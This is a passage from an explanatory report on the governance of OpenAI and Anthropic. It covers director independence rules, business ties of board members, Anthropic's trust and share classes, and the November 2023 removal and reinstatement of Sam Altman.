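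The memorandum also doesn't require a director to leave the room while colleagues discuss that director's independence. If two directors both run companies that are OpenAI customers, either one who votes that this could compromise a person's judgment in effect disqualifies both of them. Even honest directors could get this wrong, because people who have decided they can keep their own business interests separate will tend to believe the same of a colleague in the same position.

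Because the board's determination is part of the definition, an outsider can't prove a breach just by pointing to a troubling business tie. The outsider would have to show that the board never made the determination, or perhaps that no honest board could have reached it. Either is hard to show without seeing the board's reasoning or the standard it used. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and their disputes under it go to the state court in San Francisco. The attorney general's office may know more than the public, because senior people from the Group must be available to meet it every quarter, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish what they discuss.

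OpenAI's website identifies independent directors of the Foundation, the nonprofit, but paragraph 15 concerns a decision by the Group's board about its own members. The two boards overlap almost completely, so the lists may well be the same. If they are, OpenAI would lose nothing by publishing the Group's list.

### Five directors with business ties

In September 2026 the Group's board had nine members. Altman is an employee, so he cannot be independent. Critics listed some directors' commercial ties that month, but Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman were not among those directors. The other five have outside business interests that the board would need to consider when assessing their independence.

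Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots using OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, adds that Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Taylor's interests can conflict with OpenAI's mission, because Sierra has to wait if OpenAI delays a new model for safety reasons. They can also conflict with OpenAI's commercial interests, because Sierra would gain a formidable competitor if OpenAI sold similar chatbots directly.

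D'Angelo has two business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates that monitors the restructuring, calls Quora's Poe a major OpenAI customer. The *Report Card* notes that he also owns equity in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with about two months after the memorandum. Altman and Brockman own shares in Cerebras too.

Independent directors are supposed to examine transactions in which the chief executive has a personal interest. Altman had such an interest in the Cerebras deal, but D'Angelo, one of the independent directors, also owned shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo might be able to judge Altman's pay or replace him and still be the wrong person to assess the Cerebras contract. How serious this conflict is depends on how much the shares are worth to him and whether he took part in the decision.

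Ogunlesi's tie is less direct. He founded and runs Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers also gave his title as senior managing director at BlackRock, the investment company. The fund can profit from OpenAI's decisions without having a contract with it. Leading developers need more data centres to train larger models, so demand might fall if OpenAI slowed down and persuaded others to do the same. But Ogunlesi manages investments in many kinds of infrastructure, so he may not care much about one developer's schedule.

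David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince runs BNY, an American bank that mainly holds and administers investors' assets. Not For Private Gain counts both directors as conflicted because their banks are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Their earlier jobs are less of a problem because they ended too long ago for even an exchange's three-year waiting period to cover them. According to *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026), Vélez was a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital before he founded Nubank in 2013, and Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs before joining BNY.

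There are good reasons to want people like them on the board. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman, and both men run heavily regulated companies. Banks also have plenty to lose from a model that leaks their data or behaves unpredictably, so as customers they may want OpenAI to be careful. Taylor emphasised a commercial reason for appointing the pair, though not a bad one. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), he welcomed them and said their experience would help "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world".

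Taylor's tie to OpenAI is much stronger than Vince's. Taylor runs Sierra, which sells products built on OpenAI's models. BNY could presumably buy its AI from another company, and Vince's career doesn't depend on OpenAI's success. Calling Vince independent would therefore be much easier to defend than calling Taylor independent.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about recusal

OpenAI has mostly answered such concerns by pointing to its procedures. In the May 2025 letter, its lawyers told the attorney general that the board had adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy after November 2023. Their example of someone recusing themselves was Microsoft's non-voting observer, who attended board meetings for less than a year and, the lawyers wrote, took no part in any portion "that could create a conflict". Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. The example shows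 that OpenAI has recognised that a business partner shouldn't hear everything, but it doesn't show how the rule works for directors with a vote.

By September 2026 OpenAI still had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy, as Not For Private Gain noted. A narrow policy might require recusal only when the board votes on a contract with a director's own company. Taylor would then sit out the vote on a deal with Sierra but could still vote on whether to delay the model Sierra is waiting for. A broader policy would cover both decisions but could leave the board short of directors. In a discussion of prices for business customers, for example, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince would all have a stake, so four of the nine directors would have to leave.

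The directors' independence matters in practice because Altman has a financial interest in companies that do business with OpenAI. According to the *Report Card*, his stakes in roughly nine such companies are worth more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into his dealings ahead of a sale of shares. Altman can recuse himself from decisions involving these companies, but the quality of those decisions then depends on the remaining directors.

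### How large would a customer contract have to be?

If OpenAI lists its shares, an exchange's payment limits will apply to its directors for the first time. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the revenue of the company that receives the payments. Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025. With revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $1 billion a year, so a director who is chief executive of a customer could count as independent as long as the customer paid OpenAI no more than that.

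The NYSE compares the payments with the customer's revenue instead, and its limit is 2% or $1 million, whichever is greater. The results are very different:

| Customer's yearly revenue | NYSE limit on yearly payments to OpenAI | Nasdaq limit, if OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| $100 million | $2 million | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |
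| $20 billion | $400 million | $1 billion |

BNY's revenue is roughly $20 billion, so the last row roughly reflects Vince's position. If OpenAI charged an assumed $1,000 a year per user, BNY would need more than 400,000 users to cross the NYSE's limit, several times its workforce. Vince would almost certainly pass either exchange's list. Vélez probably would too, since Nubank is also a large bank.

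Taylor, though, might well fail the NYSE's test. If Sierra had revenue of $100 million, it would cross the limit by paying OpenAI just over $2 million a year, which isn't much for a company whose whole product is built on AI models. Quora could also cross the limit, because Poe has to pay developers for the models its users talk to. Both men would easily pass Nasdaq's test, since neither company is likely to pay OpenAI anything like $1 billion.

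These limits change every year. The $20 billion figure is annualised, meaning that revenue from a recent month or quarter was scaled up to a year. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 was lower, so Nasdaq's limit for that year would have been lower too. The limit has since risen with OpenAI's revenue. As OpenAI grows, a customer can pay it more without affecting the independence of the customer's chief executive under Nasdaq's rule, even if the customer depends on OpenAI as much as ever. The NYSE's limit is better at identifying a small company that relies heavily on OpenAI.

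Neither exchange's limit would apply to D'Angelo's minority stake in Cerebras, even though the contract is twenty times Nasdaq's limit for a customer in this example. OpenAI's board could still disqualify him under an exchange's second step, or under paragraph 15, because an "interest" doesn't have to be a job. Here the wording OpenAI agreed to with California is better than the exchanges' lists, if the board takes it seriously.

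### "Potentially noncompliant"

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed the memorandum point by point and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15. The coalition criticizes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but it credited OpenAI for some decisions, such as letting the safety committee delay models. It acknowledged that OpenAI meets the independence requirement on a narrow definition, because Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager. But it objected that most directors are "entangled with OpenAI's business" in ways that could affect their judgment when the mission and the company's profits diverge.

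The coalition found commercial ties for six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six also sit on the Group's board, which is the one paragraph 15 covers, so there the proportion is six out of nine. (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board soon afterwards, but he is not a director of the Group and doesn't change this count.)

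OpenAI needs five independent directors for a majority of its nine-member board. If Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are independent, it needs two more from Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. Even if Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi are all too closely involved, Vélez and Vince, whose ties look weakest, would complete the majority. The coalition's claim that OpenAI is breaking paragraph 15 would therefore be right only if at least four of those five were disqualified. That seems unlikely under an exchange's list, and under paragraph 15 the board would have to decide that merely running a large customer could compromise a director's judgment.

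OpenAI probably complies with the letter of paragraph 15. But on any strict reading, its independent majority may depend on the two bankers, who joined nine months after the memorandum. The board also can't treat customer relationships as disqualifying in general without risking its own compliance, which is awkward for the people deciding who counts as independent.

Paragraph 16 is harder to satisfy because every member of its committees must pass the test. OpenAI could fill all three with Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, though that would give three part-time directors a lot of work. If Taylor or D'Angelo sits on any of the committees, the board must have found him independent. Not For Private Gain rated compliance "uncertain" because OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the committees' existence or membership.

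The coalition asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on progress towards the mission which directors the Group considers independent, what standard it uses, and who sits on the three committees. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year but doesn't require it to cover independence. OpenAI had not published a report when the coalition wrote, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than a year after the restructuring.

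OpenAI is considering selling shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If it does, it will probably have to name its independent directors, because federal disclosure rules require a company making such an offering to identify them and describe the kinds of dealings its board considered in classifying them. The listing might not bring stricter requirements for the board as a whole, though. If the Foundation keeps its sole right to appoint the Group's directors, the Group would probably qualify as a controlled company and could opt out of the exchange's rules on an independent majority and on independent pay and nominating committees. Paragraphs 15 and 16 would still require OpenAI to have an independent majority and those committees.

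## Who appoints and removes the directors

The tests described so far cover a director's jobs, income and relatives, but not whether the chief executive can remove the director, which may affect the director's vote more than any of those. Suppose a retired judge with no ties to an AI developer passes every test and joins its board, but the chief executive holds most of the votes in director elections. If she asks for a three-month delay to a model, he can replace her before the board next meets.

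Under Delaware law, the directors of a company with shareholders can't remove one another. Shareholders can remove a director, normally by a majority of the votes and with or without cause. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used this rule by creating a special class of shares and giving it to a body that is supposed to protect the mission.

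The power to remove directors gives much less control without the power to choose their replacements. Adding seats can also have the same effect as removing directors. A group with four of seven seats loses its majority if the company adds two seats and fills them with the chief executive's friends.

Problems can also arise if nobody outside a small group can remove the people in charge. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper, calls the people who guard the mission at OpenAI and Anthropic "agents without principals" because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. That leaves them free to resist the chief executive, but also to make a terrible decision.

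### OpenAI's Class N shares

The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group. As long as it keeps even one, it has a majority of the votes in elections of the Group's directors. Its control therefore doesn't depend on the size of its stake, which was 26% after the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47%.

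The Foundation has the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. Fried and Reiter trace these powers to paragraphs 2 and 5 of the California memorandum and to matching terms in Delaware's statement. Both attorneys general expect the Foundation to use the powers to further the mission, and the attorneys general can apparently step in if it appoints directors who act against the mission or fails to remove them.

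The other shareholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation, and only up to a third of the board in any twelve months (three directors on a board of nine). If votes followed ownership in October 2025, Microsoft had more than a third of those votes (27 percentage points out of 74), so the others couldn't have removed anyone without its support. The Foundation could also immediately fill the empty seats with directors it chose. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite", and they are probably right, although losing three directors in a public vote would embarrass any board.

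The Foundation's directors choose their own successors and have full formal power to remove the Group's directors. Nine of the eleven also make up the Group's whole board, so most of the people who hold this power are also subject to it. To remove Bret Taylor from the Group's board, for example, the Foundation's directors would have to vote against their own chair, who serves with most of them on both boards.

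The Foundation also has money at stake, because much of its wealth is its share of the Group. Its directors decide which causes its grants support, and Fried and Reiter point out that holding back a profitable model would leave the directors with less to give away. Even a director who owns no shares therefore has a reason to care about OpenAI's profits, and could honestly believe that the grants do more good than the delay would.

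### What a stock market listing might change at OpenAI

Selling shares to the public would not in itself weaken the Foundation, because its majority in director elections does not shrink when the Group issues more stock. A listing would spread the other shares among many more funds and individuals, which would make it harder to gather two-thirds of their votes but might also reduce Microsoft's ability to block a removal.

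The months before a listing are riskier for the Foundation because companies usually rewrite their charters then. Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the general votes as it prepared to list. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a more drastic change that would have made the nonprofit a "significant" shareholder without control. It dropped the proposal after discussions with the two attorneys general and civic leaders. A second attempt would conflict with the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025, which require the Foundation to keep its control.

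Those conditions depend on officials willing to enforce them. Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general will always have the motivation, resources or political support to do so. But attorneys general are at least outsiders who sit on neither board and have no shares to protect.

### The trustees who choose Anthropic's directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors but have not put themselves on the board. OpenAI has largely had the same people choose directors and serve as directors. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts benefit particular people.

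Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which the company created in 2023 at the close of a funding round. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It pays no dividends and would receive nothing if the company were wound up, though Anthropic gives the trust a modest sum for expenses. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust does not gain financially when the company does well.

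Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei therefore has a say, but no vote, in choosing the people who choose most of his board. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee whom the others find difficult could lose the seat within a year without being dismissed.

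Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic introduced as an expert in law, governance and international affairs, joined the trust in January 2026. On July 9, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026).

By late October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: Bernanke, Stubbs, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who is chair, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. Two of the four had been trustees for less than six months when Anthropic's shares began trading.

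The current trustees are distinguished people who don't need Anthropic's approval and hold no equity in it, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The original five included one such researcher, Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can hire experts or ask for advice, but they may still find it hard to judge whether a director with a strong opinion about a model's dangers is right.

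The trust's other powers are limited. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the listing, the trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions but could not veto them. The OpenAI Foundation can veto some major transactions.

Anthropic's safety policy also requires both the trust and the board to approve the risk report when the company wants to go ahead with a model mainly because competitors' models already pose similar risks (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

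### A majority that took three years

At first the trust could elect one of five directors. It would gain a second seat in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised both amounts long before those dates, and in February 2026 alone it raised $30 billion. It later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the trust.

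The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on April 14, 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned, which left three trust appointees on a board of six. Under the charter at the time, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Kreps's seat was still vacant in early October. The trust had the legal right to a majority throughout, but its appointees made up a majority for only about a month before Kreps resigned.

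Sources disagree about who the trust's other appointees were. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, among the four appointees in April, along with Narasimhan, Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. But loops places her in a seat elected by common shareholders and infers, by elimination, that the trust chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust used one of its four seats on an executive whom the board is supposed to supervise.

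The trust's majority also had limits when all four of its seats were filled. Under the charter in force that spring, certain decisions could require the support of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the board, and four of seven directors is only 57%. An unpublished agreement with investors listed those decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the trust's majority could do alone. Anthropic removed this rule from the charter in September 2026, though loops suspects that the agreement still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers.

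The same charter required the trust's consent for Anthropic to change the size of the board, unless the trust elected at least half of any new directors. This protects the trust's majority when it holds four of seven seats. If the company added two seats and the trust filled only one, the trust would still hold five of nine.

### The founders' single share

Anthropic reorganised its shares before going public in November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders collective voting control over most corporate matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five resulting share classes.

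| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
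| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a share class called Class N, but OpenAI's gives the Foundation control, while Anthropic's keeps Amazon and Google from voting.

Anthropic's Class F stock is a single share. The founders vote it together, and if a majority of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The Amodeis are only two of the seven founders, so they can't use it on their own. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes.

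Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit are about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10%. Their share of the general vote is five times that. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

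Together, the trust and the founders can elect every director. Public shareholders can vote for the seats that the trust doesn't fill, but the founders outvote them whenever a majority of the seven agree. The Class F share does not let the founders remove a director whom the trust has chosen.

Sharma notes that the new charter gives the trust a majority of the board but adds approval requirements for one of its seats. That majority is four of seven seats, so if the trust couldn't get approval for a fourth director, it would have only three people on the board and no majority.

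The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, explains that the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, so a fund that disliked a director's vote on safety would normally have to wait for that director's term to end. Most large American companies have switched from staggered terms to annual elections to make directors more responsive to shareholders, but Anthropic apparently wants its later directors to be somewhat less responsive.

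### Who can overrule the trust

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked developers' safety practices, objected early on that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details and, in the project's view, had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The objection was partly right. The lawyers who designed the trust had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", since stockholders could presumably use it to remove the trustees and the directors those trustees had appointed. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still could not say how large the majority had to be. On October 22, days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street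 Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

The lawyers defended the power as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Trustees choose their own successors and have no money at risk, so investors would want some protection if the trustees began to act recklessly or strangely. The required majority was also meant to rise as the trust gained experience and the technology grew more powerful. On that account, the trust would be easiest to undo while it was new and untested, and would become harder to undo as Anthropic's models became more dangerous.

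Anthropic finally filed the trust agreement along with its plans to go public, after the founders had their new share. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust; the founders can't do so alone. Class E gives employees votes on only a few matters, but this appears to be an important one.

If that reading is right, the people who can now overrule the trust are mostly the people its directors supervise. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, and most Class E holders work for them. This danger differs from the ones raised by AI Lab Watch, which worried about stockholders in general, and by Fried and Reiter, who wrote about profit-seeking investors.

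Employees might refuse to go along if the founders tried to remove a check on themselves, since many presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission. But employees with stock also lose money when a model is delayed. Fried and Reiter cite an argument that workers paid in equity will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly took the chief executive's side in November 2023, when their own shares were at stake.

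Suppose the trust's four directors conclude that Dario Amodei is taking unacceptable risks and vote to dismiss him as chief executive. Four votes out of seven would normally be enough. The founders could keep him on the board as a director, because their shares let them elect some of its members, but they couldn't remove the four. To reverse the decision, they would have to persuade the four directors or the trustees, or win enough employee support to overrule the trust, and Amodei would be out of the job in the meantime.

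The trust can appoint directors who are willing to say no, and those directors can act before anyone overrules them. But the trust has much less power to make a decision last if the founders and staff are united against it. No public dispute has yet tested these powers or their limits.

### Who can sue to enforce the trust

The trust agreement also limits who can sue to enforce it. According to Sharma, outside shareholders need at least 10% of the voting power, not counting the founders' special share or any shares the trustees own. They must have held it continuously for a year and must keep it until the case ends. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

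The number of shares in the public benefit fund suggests that the company has about 17 billion in total, worth some $1.5 trillion at November's price of $88.91. Even if only half of those shares carried votes, a group would need about $75 billion of stock to reach the 10 percent required to sue. Only $2 million of stock is needed to sue over the balancing of profit and public benefit. Nobody who first bought shares in the public offering can meet the one-year requirement before November 2027.

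In practice, enforcing the agreement depends on insiders. The trustees could sue the founders for breaking it, and the company or the founders could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties. But if the trustees and founders agreed to let the trust become a formality, hardly anyone could challenge them under the agreement. The public could not, and Anthropic's trust has no equivalent of the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

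### Could the trust be too strong?

Fried and Reiter emphasise the risk that mission guardians will do too much and damage their own cause. They call this "double trouble", because investors lose money and the mission suffers. They also accept the risk that most critics fear, that guardians will give in to investors.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value.

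In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. Ben & Jerry's directors had considered those sales contrary to the company's mission, but their decision made the sales harder to stop. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman also backfired, because it nearly wiped out the investors and led some of the company's most safety-minded researchers to leave.

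They therefore see Anthropic's kill switch as a sensible precaution, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions, and investors will be more willing to put up money. They expect other companies that appoint such trustees to copy the idea. They also admit that the switch makes the trust more likely to do too little.

The evidence for double trouble comes from two companies, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Both boards made choices that other guardians need not repeat. A board that loses a fight may have had too much power, had too little, or used it badly. Ben & Jerry's directors couldn't stop Unilever from going around them, and OpenAI's couldn't keep their decision in force. It's hard to conclude from this that they would have served their missions better if investors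 had been able to fire them.

Fried and Reiter also argue that a large majority of investors would be unlikely to pull the switch if humanity were really in danger. This is the weakest part of their argument, because people would not agree in advance on whether humanity was in danger. A director might see a worrying test result as a reason to stop, while an investor might see it as a flaw to fix after the release. The trust exists for such disagreements, and the people with the most money at stake would be the most likely to think the directors had overreacted.

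Someone should still be able to override the trustees, because five people who choose their own successors could become careless or fall under one person's influence. That power would be safer with people who have less to gain from the next model. It could go to an attorney general or a court, or the vote could exclude the founders' shares. Anthropic has instead given its founders a large say in the decision. They probably care more about the mission than an ordinary shareholder does, but they are also the people the trust most needs to be able to restrain.

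### Anthropic as a controlled company

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees, but it must still follow the rules on audit committees. The usual justification is that someone who owns most of a company can look after their own investment without independent directors.

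Anthropic qualifies for an exemption from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors because the trust has the power to elect most of the board, according to KSL. The justification for the exemption fits badly, since the trust has no investment to protect. The exemption is a side effect of creating a trust to keep the company's managers in check.

Anthropic uses the exemption to have its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. She therefore helps recommend people for the board that supervises her and her brother. The trust still makes the final choice for its own seats. A recommendation matters more when the founders, including Amodei, make the final choice.

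Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director, so the board must have found him independent. The Amodeis cannot be independent because both are executives. Nasdaq's list would probably not disqualify Narasimhan even if Novartis were a large customer. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 5% of that one quarter's revenue is $840 million, far more than a drug company is likely to spend on AI models in a year. Being a former White House official does not disqualify Liddell. Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who held the preferred shareholders' seat before the listing, could also count as independent, because owning shares does not disqualify a director.

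Anthropic could therefore probably meet the usual requirement that a majority of directors be independent. Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the company's safety and risk committee, a body that no exchange requires. Both are outsiders, although neither has a background in AI research.

### Companies where the founders simply hold the votes

At other leading AI developers, no separate body chooses directors on the public's behalf. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, each hold enough votes to elect or remove the whole board. At Alphabet, shares with ten votes each give Larry Page and Sergey Brin about half the votes between them, so they can usually decide an election if they agree.

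Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors have often done well from such companies. A director at Meta who wants to stop a release has to convince Zuckerberg or risk losing the seat, while a director chosen by Anthropic's trust can vote against the founders without needing their support at the next election.

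## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors governed a nonprofit and chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out. They dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17. By the following Tuesday night, he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

Much of the evidence about those five days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The trial ended in May 2026 when the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The witnesses testified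 under oath but were recalling events at least two years old. GeekWire points out that Musk's side also chose many of the exhibits to support his claims.

### Four votes out of six

Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left in 2023, shrinking the board from nine to six and the majority he needed from five votes to four. The three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, shared his concerns, so their votes and his would be enough.

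The three outside directors also needed Sutskever's vote. If he had sided with Altman and the president, Greg Brockman, the board would have tied three to three and Altman would have stayed. Sutskever, an employee who held equity and reported to Altman, therefore cast the deciding vote.

At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He also thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

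The outside directors also had complaints. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, from which he said he did not benefit, and that he had overstated how many changes to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved. Toner told the court that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, not on any one incident (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

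On Thursday, November 16, the other four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him on a video call the next day. OpenAI (2023) then announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. The board now had four members, three of them outsiders.

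### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers left the same day. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

Over the weekend the directors discussed bringing Altman back but could not agree with him on terms. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and announced that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that his company was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

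On Monday employees began signing a letter telling the board that they might leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 500 had signed when InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* appeared. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 signatures by late afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day, or 97% of the 770 staff. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but nobody seems to have doubted that most of the staff had signed.

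Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called the move "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. The three outside directors held out for another day.

### Why the decision did not last

After Sutskever changed his mind, the outside directors still had three of the board's four votes, but they gave in because they were about to be in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

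Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back quickly, whatever they thought of the board's complaints. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company broke up, the sale might have fallen through and the shares might have become worthless.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable. Employees who resign in protest usually risk their income and unvested equity. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to register it when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the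 cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported.

Nadella testified that he did not want to hire everyone at OpenAI, and that his greatest fear was that they would go to a competitor. He seems to have been sincere, since Microsoft had already invested $13 billion in OpenAI and would have had to spend billions more to hire its staff. But he could offer them jobs, and the directors had nothing comparable to persuade them to stay.

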